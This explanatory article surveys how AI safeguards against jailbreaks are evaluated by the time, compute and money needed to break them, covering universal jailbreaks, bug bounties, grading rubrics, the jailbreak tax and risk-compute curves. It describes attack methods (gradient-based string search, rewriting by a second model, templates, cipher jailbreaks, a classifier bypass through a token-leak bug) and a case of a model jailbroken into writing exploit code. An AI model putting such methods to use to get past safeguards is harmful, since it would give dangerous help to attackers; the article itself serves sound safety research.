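# Measuring AI safeguards by what it costs to break them

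## From whether an attack exists to what it costs

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A tester can judge a safeguard by asking whether any input gets past it, or how much expert time, computing and money an attacker needs to find one. For about a decade, researchers who attacked machine-learning systems mostly asked whether a successful attack existed, and they nearly always found one. Since 2024, AI developers, government testers and independent researchers have also begun to report the time, computing and money an attack takes.

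The older research dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a model to make mistakes. Typically, the input was a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled the altered version. The equivalent for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a jailbreak, which is an input or prompting strategy that gets harmful help from the model despite its safeguards.

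Suppose a restaurant runs a chatbot that has access to the recipe for the house mustard but must keep it secret. The developer trains the model to decline when a customer asks for the recipe, which is called refusal training. The developer can also add an input classifier, a separate model that screens each message before the chatbot answers, and an output classifier, which screens the answer and blocks it if it contains the recipe. A customer who gets the recipe anyway has found a jailbreak. If the same method also extracts nearly all the restaurant's other recipes, it is a universal jailbreak, though the threshold for "nearly all" varies by study. The restaurant might pay people to look for jailbreaks so that it can fix the weaknesses they find, which is called red teaming. If they make 200 attempts and get the recipe 50 times, the attack success rate is 25%. Many studies count target requests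 instead of attempts, such as how many of 100 secret recipes the attack extracts.

Real classifiers have to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes classifiers trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A classifier that blocked both might be harder to get past, but customers would not tolerate it for long.

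### A decade of broken defenses

Szegedy and co-authors showed in 2014 that small, deliberately computed changes to an input could mislead deep neural networks, and researchers then proposed many defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports that later evaluations found most of these defenses flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out.

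*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tallies defenses that attackers have beaten. In early work, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. An attacker uses the gradient to find the change to an input that most damages the model's answer. These defenses hid or scrambled the gradient without fixing the underlying weakness, so attackers beat all seven by exploiting that weakness in other ways.

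*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which beat these defenses, also explained how to test a defense with adaptive attacks. The tester builds an adaptive attack after the defense is completely specified, using full knowledge of it and staying within a threat model (a statement of what the attacker may do). The paper suggested running many attacks and counting only the most successful one for each image. If one attack succeeds, the defense gets no credit for withstanding the others or for how hard the successful one was to devise.

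In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses, even though the defenses' inventors had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each needs careful tuning to its target. Each of these results had therefore taken skilled labor, but earlier evaluation papers had concentrated on showing that a defense did not work and included little about the effort needed to break it.

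Some defenses did hold up, within limits. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, remains robust in experiments. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to different types of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer, but that size is typically smaller than changes that are already invisible to people.

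Schwinn and colleagues warned that language models would repeat the pattern, and gave an example. Another group had published a filter with a certified guarantee a month after the attack it was meant to stop. The guarantee held only if the attacker's text contained a recognizably harmful instruction. Schwinn and colleagues used text without one and got a harmful reply past the filter. In 2025 Nasr and co-authors used adaptive attacks on twelve recent language-model defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time, though most of the defenses had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

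How much this record proves is debatable. Schwinn and colleagues attribute part of the lack of progress to faulty evaluation, as do Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, so better testing might yet produce better defenses. But when nearly every system can be broken, people comparing systems can't distinguish good ones from bad ones by testing only whether each can be broken.

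### Two models with the same score

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. A user asks each of them to write a defamatory article about a public figure. The first complies at once, and the second refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. If the tester allows ten attempts and records only whether any of them worked, both models score a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

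Simple arithmetic shows how general this is. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When *p* is 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds more than 99% of the time. When *p* is 1%, ten attempts produce a success about 10% of the time, but five hundred do so more than 99% of the time. The success rate against any model with a weakness approaches 100% as the tester makes more attempts, so a reported rate means little without the number of attempts.

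Attempts also differ in how much computation they need. Beyer and colleagues compare two common automated attacks at their default settings. One searches for a string of characters by optimization and needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of a model's computation). The other has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly and needs up to 60,000, not counting those used to judge the answers. Measured success rates are also subject to ordinary measurement error. With 75 successes on 150 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also ran the same attack on the same model under several reasonable technical settings, always with a system prompt, and got success rates between 71% and 85%.

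The thought experiment also has a limit. Ten attempts at a chatbot take only a few minutes, so a tenfold increase in the effort needed to break a model can still leave it very easy to break. The ratio between two models shows which is stronger, but whether the stronger one would deter anybody depends on the total effort needed to break it.

### Ciphers and safes

Other branches of security settled long ago on measuring the effort an attack takes. In cryptography an attack always exists, because anyone can read an encrypted message by trying every possible key. But a cipher with 128-bit keys has $2^{128}$ of them, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need roughly $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Users of the cipher rely on the search taking that long and don't need proof that the right key is impossible to guess.

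The classical name for this quantity is the work factor. IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor*, an entry adapted from a US government security glossary, defines it as the estimated effort or time that a potential adversary "with specified expertise and resources" would need to overcome a protective measure. A work factor is incomplete without a stated attacker, because the same measure can take one attacker far longer to overcome than another. For example, a four-letter password has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

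Burglary ratings for safes specify the attacker's tools and working time. A column in *Communications of the ACM*'s *Inside Risks* series describes how Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, employs expert safecrackers to attack actual safes. A safe rated TL-15 resists a burglar with safecracking tools for 15 minutes of working time. The dealer Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* page lists common tools: hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and pressure-applying devices. The standard behind the rating, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), also specifies that testers attack the door and front face for TL-15. Buyers understand that the safe can eventually be opened, and an owner can compare the 15 minutes with how long a guard takes to arrive.

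AI safeguards are more like safes than ciphers, because testers have to measure their strength by having skilled attackers try to break them and timing the attempts. A cipher's work factor is calculated from how long exhaustive guessing would take, and it holds only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. Most attacks on software, including jailbreaks, work by finding a mistake in the design, and no formula predicts how long that search will take.

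The *Inside Risks* column, written when the Center for Internet Security was new and planned to rate computer products in this way, argued that the idea would fail. Safecracking tools change slowly, but new network attacks appear all the time, so a rating might be obsolete within weeks. Software is too complex to test fully, and any update would require a new test. Ratings would cover components in isolation, though components that are secure alone can fail when they interact, and careless configuration can make even the best ones insecure. The objection most relevant to jailbreaks is that a sophisticated computer attack takes almost no effort to repeat once someone has published it, whereas a burglar who has opened one safe must still spend time opening the next. It is then unclear what rating a server should have if it scored 10 out of 10 the day before the attack was published.

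### Discovery cost, use cost and economic robustness

That objection is a reason to split the cost in two. Discovery cost is the time, computing or money that an attacker spends until the first working jailbreak. Use cost is what each further use of a known jailbreak costs, including accounts that the provider shuts down and the risk of getting caught. Attack cost is both together, for a stated attacker with a stated goal. If discovery costs *D*, each use costs *u* on average, and the goal takes *n* uses, the attack cost is

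$$D + nu.$$

Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to discover and $5 per use. An attacker who needs 100 answers pays $10,500, or $105 an answer. If that attacker posts the jailbreak on a public forum, the next attacker has almost no discovery cost and pays about $500 for 100 answers. A tester who reported only the $10,000 would capture most of the first attacker's cost but greatly overstate the cost to later attackers, who face the same safeguard.

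A safeguard is economically robust against a particular attacker when the attack costs that attacker more than *V*, the value of the goal to them, so that *D* + *nu* > *V*. This is a weaker property than having no successful attack at all. The same system can be economically robust against a bored student but not against a well-funded group with a great deal to gain. A system can also lose this robustness suddenly, when a cheap attack becomes public. Formal arguments that every model of some class must have inputs that defeat it concern whether attacks exist, and do not by themselves determine any of these quantities.

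Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that because attackers have limited budgets and look for a return, defenders should give up on perfect robustness and aim at "raising the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors". Making attacks expensive could then do as much good as making them fail. Their experiments measure the computation that attacks consume, so they don't test this claim about how attackers behave. The argument would be weaker for attackers who don't weigh costs against returns.

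### The first reports of cost

Anthropic made an early public statement of the new measure on February 3, 2025, in its post on Constitutional Classifiers. The company conceded that the system might not stop every universal jailbreak, and added that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. But it said it believed that the few jailbreaks that get through "require far more effort to discover" when the classifiers are running. The post still reported ordinary attack success rates as well.

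Five days later FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, posted a talk on its website by Xander Davies, who led the safeguards team at what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025), he contrasted typical charts from 2024, which showed attacks succeeding 100% of the time against many systems, with Anthropic's new results, in which the number of successful attackers fell quickly as the task got harder. He thought preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard, but finding and fixing them quickly looked more tractable.

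By December 2025 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was using expert time as a headline measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, and gives search times ranging from 10 minutes for one system to more than seven hours for another released six months later. A test of only whether a jailbreak exists would not distinguish these two systems. The institute has continued to measure expert time, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* cites a figure of six hours for a 2026 OpenAI model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies called time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones. One reason it is rough is that testers can build on earlier work. In the 10-minute result, they used a vulnerability that was already public, so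 someone else had done most of the work of discovering it.

In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates in dollars rather than hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that "every frontier AI model has a price to break" and estimates, for each of four leading models, what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own automated toolkit. The announcement cautions that the figure measures how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it on a market. Like the institute's hours, it covers only finding the jailbreak and excludes what an attacker then spends or risks in using it.

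## What counts as breaking a safeguard

These first reports give the hours and dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Testers differ on how many harmful requests to try, how many of those the model must answer, and how good the answers must be, and each choice changes the figures.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

The full research paper behind Anthropic's February 2025 post explains why the company focused on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic was mainly concerned that people with no scientific training could use a chatbot to do work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that normally takes an expert. Researchers call this kind of help uplift. Anthropic argued that a novice gets significant uplift only if the model's answers meet three conditions. They have to be reliable, because a novice can't check a scientific claim and may act on a wrong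 one. They have to cover the great majority of the questions that come up, because a complex process has many steps. They also have to be detailed and specific, not general knowledge. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, and in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

This reasoning applies to novices. A trained chemist could notice a wrong answer and work out a missing one, so a jailbreak that works on only a third of the questions might still be useful to them. The cost of a universal jailbreak is therefore a much better measure of the difficulty a novice faces than of the difficulty a chemist faces.

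### How many questions, and how much detail

The 2025 paper describes a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Participants tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if its detail score was at least half the average for a helpful-only model, a version of Claude trained to help with everything, including harmful requests. A universal jailbreak had to get all ten questions answered. Anthropic also applied a stricter standard, which required answers to be about as detailed as the helpful-only model's. The company's public demo in February 2025 had eight questions.

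In a 2026 paper on newer classifiers, Anthropic again used eight questions and the half-detail standard. It called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five questions answered, and universal if it got all eight. The paper's headline result uses a stricter test, under which no attack on the final system got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The 2026 paper also loosens the wording of the definition it cites from the 2025 paper, requiring success on a majority of queries in a domain rather than "the vast majority".

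*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The report gives this threshold as "greater than" 75% in one place and "at least" 75% in another. This affects only a jailbreak that works on exactly 54 of the 72 requests.

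A looser threshold makes a safeguard look easier to break. Suppose a jailbreak gets a good enough answer 80% of the time, independently for each question, and an attacker can invent a new such jailbreak every ten hours. The table gives the chance that one of these jailbreaks passes each test, and the average time the attacker needs to find one that does.

| Test | Answers needed | Chance of passing | Average time |
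|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 bounty | 10 of 10 | 11% | 93 hours |
| Anthropic, 2026, universal | 8 of 8 | 17% | 60 hours |
| Anthropic, 2026, high-risk | 6 of 8 | 80% | 13 hours |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | 54 of 72 | 88% | 11 hours |

The attacker and the safeguard are the same in every row, but the highest cost is about eight times the lowest. The required level of detail can matter even more. If this jailbreak's answers were as detailed as the undefended model's only half the time, it would pass an eight-question test requiring that detail 0.4% of the time, and the attacker would need about 2,560 hours.

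In Anthropic's data, too, the success rate depends on what counts as a break. In the 2026 paper, red teamers sent 695,000 queries to a system with the older classifiers and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which got all eight questions answered. That is one success per 53,000 queries if every high-risk vulnerability counts, and one per 174,000 if all eight questions must be answered. In the 2025 bounty, the result also depended on how much detail an answer needed. Nine reports got more than six questions answered at half detail, but none got more than five answered at full detail.

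The choice of questions matters too. At half detail, more than 30 bounty reports answered the easiest of the ten questions and only four answered the hardest. Anthropic recommends using questions that a real attacker would need answered. Timm and colleagues tried to exclude requests that are harmful only because of their stated purpose. In their example, an attacker who wants to know how to get a gun to shoot a crowd can leave out the shooting and ask an ordinary question about getting a gun. Experts checked half of the requests for this problem, but they agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have legitimate uses.

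Testers also have to decide which failures count. One bounty report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. The company did not count this as a weakness in the classifier, which had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a study of what it costs to break the whole product should count the failure, because an attacker would still have received the harmful text.

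### Grading the answers

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so these studies use language models to grade them against a rubric, a list of the details that a useful answer should contain. Anthropic had a helpful-only model answer each question several times, then used a language model to turn the information those answers shared into a rubric. In the restaurant example, the rubric for the mustard recipe might list twelve details, such as the type of seed, the amount of vinegar and the soaking time. If the unguarded chatbot's answers contain ten of these on average, an answer containing five reaches the half-detail threshold.

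A rubric score measures how many of the expected details appear in an answer, so an unhelpful answer can score well. On a rubric for making mustard, a long essay on the history of mustard could earn a high score by mentioning seeds, vinegar, salt and turmeric, even if nobody could make mustard from it. Anthropic found that the best bounty reports had mostly succeeded in similar ways. Some participants got very long answers full of tangential technical content. Others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless and still earned points for general information. Anthropic concluded that red teamers had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Such grading errors make a safeguard look easier to break than it is.

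For most of the program, Anthropic told participants which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. This made the task easier than it would be for a novice trying to build a real weapon, who would have no such help. However, participants were paid for answers with half the detail and had little reason to go further, so the lack of full-detail successes is weaker evidence of the safeguards' strength than it seems.

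Automated graders also miss real successes. Timm and colleagues required each answer to pass three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and coverage of the rubric, and compared the results with human labels on 600 answers. The graders passed 2.3% of the answers that people had labeled failures and rejected 23.6% of those labeled successes.

Those misses have a large effect on a 75% threshold. If a jailbreak truly works on a share *r* of requests, the graders will on average record a success rate of

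$$0.764\,r + 0.023\,(1-r).$$

For this to reach 75%, *r* must be about 98%. A jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but the graders missed about 11% of successes in cyber and a third in biology. At a uniform miss rate of a third, even a perfect biological jailbreak would usually fall short, yet FAR.AI's tests found ten universal ones for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the misses mean that FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks and so overestimated what they cost to find. Timm and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted.

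Red teamers, not weapons scientists, labelled the answers. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess but did not check its accuracy, so a confident, detailed answer would pass even if it was wrong.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Anthropic emphasizes breadth partly because the chances of failure compound quickly over many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, the attacker needs the model's help with each, and each step has an independent 60% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

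An appendix to the 2025 paper contains a more detailed version. Anthropic assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time when the model's answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, and 50% of the time when it has half the detail. The most successful participant in the bounty had matched full detail on six of the ten questions, counting all of that person's reports together. The appendix therefore gives the attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail. The chance that a step succeeds is then

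$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

For a project of *N* steps, the safeguard divides the attacker's chance of success by $(0.95/0.77)^N$. With ten steps, the chance falls about eightfold, from 60% to 7%. With fifty steps, it falls about 36,000-fold, from about 8% to two in a million. Anthropic gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold for fifty steps and stresses that the model is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on the number of steps, which Anthropic chose for the example and did not measure.

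The model also assumes that the steps are independent. If 60% of attackers have a method that works on all ten steps and the rest have nothing, each step still succeeds 60% of the time on average, but the whole project also succeeds 60% of the time, about a hundred times more often than if the steps were independent. A universal jailbreak creates this kind of dependence, so the model's low success rates apply only until somebody finds one.

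The model also doesn't allow retries. If the attacker can try each step twice, the chance of completing a step rises from 60% to 84%, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% to 17%. With three tries per step, the chance of completing all ten is 52%. But an attacker can only repeat a step if they know it failed. A novice may follow a wrong answer for several more steps before noticing a problem, and then not know which answer caused it. Anthropic accepts that novices could recover from some errors by asking further questions, but the appendix leaves this out.

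Real steps also differ in difficulty, which can help or hurt the attacker. Nine steps at 65% and one at 15% have the same average as ten at 60%, but the chance of completing all of them is only 0.3% because the hard step usually fails. But an attacker who can find eight of the steps in a textbook needs the model for only two, and at 60% each, the chance of completing both is 36%. These calculations therefore support the general claim that partial protection can do a lot against a novice with a long project and few chances to retry, but they don't support any particular figure for how much.

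### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past a safeguard and still make the model worse at its work. For example, a model has more chances to make mistakes when a prompt has it read and write in code. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues called this loss the jailbreak tax and measured it on questions with known answers, including mathematics problems. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost under the jailbreak. If a model gets 80% of questions right normally and 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. The tax was as high as 91% for some attacks and almost zero for others, and how often an attack worked did not clearly predict its tax. The tax was no lower for larger models in a comparison of three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

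Anthropic's 2026 paper on classifiers also found large losses. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The second score is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

More recent evidence suggests that defenders can't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%.

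Most of these jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. This partly explains the result and may also be why it differs from the earlier one, which came from other attacks and another family of models. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack by Davies and co-authors. It got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful test questions and reduced the protected models' accuracy by less than 5%.

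The tax remains for some kinds of task. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, which the model works through by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Small losses also compound over many steps. If a 7.7% tax reduced the success rate of each step in Anthropic's model from 95% to about 88%, a ten-step project would succeed 27% of the time instead of 60%. With Haiku's tax, it would succeed about 1% of the time.

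Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and used harmless biology questions in place of harmful ones. Most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. The researchers still advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax, so the average matters little.

### When one answer is enough

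*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because Anthropic's conditions for uplift matter much less there. An attacker who wants to break into one widely used program may need only one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), so the jailbreak doesn't have to work on other requests. Reliability matters less too, because the attacker can try the code on a test machine first. In the cost formula *D* + *nu*, *n* is 1, and *D* is the cost of discovering a narrow jailbreak, which can be far lower than the cost of discovering a universal one.

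The two standards gave different results in the 2025 bounty. The safeguard held by the universal standard, because nobody got all ten questions answered. But at least four reports included answers to even the hardest question at half detail, so participants who pooled their methods could have covered the whole list at that level without any of them having a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic replies that a jailbreak's narrowness limits what an attacker can do with it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity. The post discusses a case that led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon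 researchers had gotten the model to find several software flaws and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same code, and concluded that the jailbreak had given the researchers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

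The Fable 5 defense depends more on whether other models could have found the same flaws than on how narrow the jailbreak was. If none could have, the jailbreak would have been just as narrow but much more serious. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that largely reflects this. Breadth is one of its four factors. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Graders may raise a rating above the calculated score but not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single very severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

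The draft illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The reply is stronger for weapons that take many steps to build, because a novice who gets one good answer still has to complete the rest of the project. Even for these weapons, it is weaker when an expert is stuck on one step.

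At present, the developer usually also decides how severe a narrow jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers have an incentive to understate what they find, and that the rubrics they use to grade reports are often unpublished and differ between companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff report jailbreaks to these companies. He and Barton-Cooper welcome Anthropic's draft scale, but they want developers to publish their rubrics and an independent body to do the grading.

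## How attack cost is calculated

Once testers agree on what counts as a break, they need a unit to measure the effort it took. They have used hours of expert work, queries, computing operations and dollars, but each leaves out something a real attacker would have to spend.

### Hours, queries, operations and dollars

Hours are the natural unit for attacks that people devise by hand, but experts differ in how much they can do in an hour. Someone who has already broken ten similar systems might need an afternoon for an attack that would take a capable newcomer a month. Hours also leave out the computers the attackers used. The time also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reported that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

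Queries are easier to count. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, counts them in its public tracker of AI hazards. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These attacks were prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material a model reads. But a one-line question and a fifty-page document each count as one query. The count also leaves out work the attacker does elsewhere, such as perfecting an attack on a different model first.

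Very different attacks can be compared by counting the computing operations they use. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a TFLOP is a trillion of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) includes computational effort in its definition of an attacker's capability, alongside what the attacker knows and how far they may alter an input. The number of operations doesn't depend on the chip or its rental price. However, it leaves out human ingenuity, so the count is tiny even for a template that took someone a month to invent.

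The published dollar figures cover API charges, which are what a company bills customers whose programs send requests to its model, but they leave out labor, computing and new accounts, which could also be counted in dollars. If the company halves its API prices, its safeguard becomes half as expensive to break by this measure, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Suppose an expert works for six hours at $100 an hour and sends 2,000 queries at 2 cents each. The attack costs $640, but a tester who counts only API charges would report $40.

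The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale without units. Graders rate from zero to three how easy a jailbreak is to discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A grade can reflect skill and luck, which are hard to price, but nobody can add it to the cost of using a jailbreak or compare it with what the attacker stands to gain.

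### The cheapest attack and the luckiest attacker

A system's attack cost is the lowest cost of any attack that reaches the goal, not the average over all attacks, because an attacker with several working methods will use the one that costs least. This holds whatever unit the cost is measured in. Making a safe's door thicker doesn't help if a burglar can take the key from a desk in a minute instead of drilling for an hour.

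The cost of breaking a safeguard is hard to measure precisely. A tester who breaks a system for $500 has shown only that it costs at most $500 to break, since someone else may know a cheaper way. If all of a tester's attacks fail, other attacks might still succeed, so testing with weak attacks makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that this was happening with language models. Human jailbreakers were still outperforming automated attacks, which often fell well short of complete success even against models without defenses.

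Cost also varies with luck. Suppose an attacker has a large supply of candidate jailbreaks, each costs $10 to test, and one in a hundred works. The average cost of finding one that works is $1,000. But half of attackers who search this way will pay less than about $690, one in ten will pay $110 or less, and one in twenty will pay more than about $3,000. If a hundred people search separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds on the first candidate, for $10.

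The attacker's goals can vary in difficulty too. Gray Swan's figure of 2.3% within 15 attacks could mean that every test scenario was equally hard and an attacker would need about 650 attempts on average. It could also mean that 2.3% of the scenarios were broken on the first attempt and the rest could never be broken. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record how the success rate grows as the attacker makes more attempts.

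### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot this growth as a risk-compute curve. The vertical axis shows what they call risk, the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded so far. The horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per request. The attacker makes a limited number of attempts at each request and stops at the first success.

Suppose an attacker wants ten secret recipes from the restaurant's chatbot, and each attempt uses 10 TFLOPs. The attacker tries once for each recipe and gets three, so the first point on the curve is 30% at 10 TFLOPs. The attacker then tries again for the other seven and gets two more. The 17 attempts use 170 TFLOPs in total, an average of 17 TFLOPs per recipe, so the second point is 50% at 17 TFLOPs.

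One of the two numbers Ehghaghi and colleagues use to summarize each curve is the compute needed to reach 50% success, which is 17 TFLOPs in the example. This is an average over all the recipes requested, including those the attacker failed to get, so the attacker spent 34 TFLOPs per recipe obtained. When an attack never succeeds on half the requests, they record the compute as infinite. Their experiments allowed only ten attempts per request, so an infinite value means only that ten attempts weren't enough.

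The other number is average efficiency, which measures how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole curve. Its definition is the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation:

$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{C_{\max}}\int R\,dC.$$

As written, this formula gives the average height of the curve, which is a fraction with no units. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation behind them seems to divide by computation a second time. The measure is most useful when an attack never reaches 50%. Against one version of Tulu 3, an open model, two of the attacks had an infinite cost by the 50% measure, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

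The study tested ten open models with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main test set was HarmBench, which has 200 harmful requests in six categories, and a second set gave very similar rankings. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each test ten times with different random starting points. They used three attacks. The first is a gradient-based search for a string of characters, which tries 128 versions at every step. In the second, another language model rewrites the request. The third uses a small set of ready-made templates and was the cheapest.

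The computation for each attack is estimated using the standard approximation that running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations. One pass through a seven-billion-parameter (7B) model with 100 tokens therefore takes 1.4 TFLOPs. One step of the gradient-based attack needs the equivalent of 131 passes, or about 183 TFLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to see how model size affects attack cost. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% success, with the success rate after ten attempts in parentheses.

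| Model size | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 TFLOPs (99%) | 15.5 TFLOPs (99%) | 8.2 TFLOPs (99%) |
| 3B | 173.7 TFLOPs (81%) | 33.9 TFLOPs (97%) | 13.4 TFLOPs (98%) |
| 7B | 399.7 TFLOPs (73%) | 38.9 TFLOPs (97%) | 22.8 TFLOPs (94%) |

The cost of the gradient-based attack rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the cost of the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker who can use templates has no reason to pay for the gradient-based attack, so the largest model is only 2.8 times as expensive to break as the smallest.

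Some of the difference between these two ratios comes from how the study counts computation. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest one, so each pass through it uses about 15 times as much computation, even if it is no harder to fool. That accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. In the template attack, by contrast, each attempt includes a fixed amount of computation for the judge, a separate 8B model that checks whether the attack worked. This fixed amount makes small and large targets look more alike than they are. At the typical text lengths in the paper, one judgment should take about 32 TFLOPs, while the 7B model needs only about 3.5 TFLOPs to write its answer. However, the published totals for templates are lower than this estimate for a single judgment, so the judge's actual share is unclear.

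Even without the cost calculations, the success rates support the main finding. With ten attempts, the gradient-based attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73% as the models grew, while the template attack's fell only to 94%. All three attacks are cheap to run. For all 200 requests, the gradient-based attack took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, and the other two took an hour at most. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request for the gradient-based attack and half a cent for the others.

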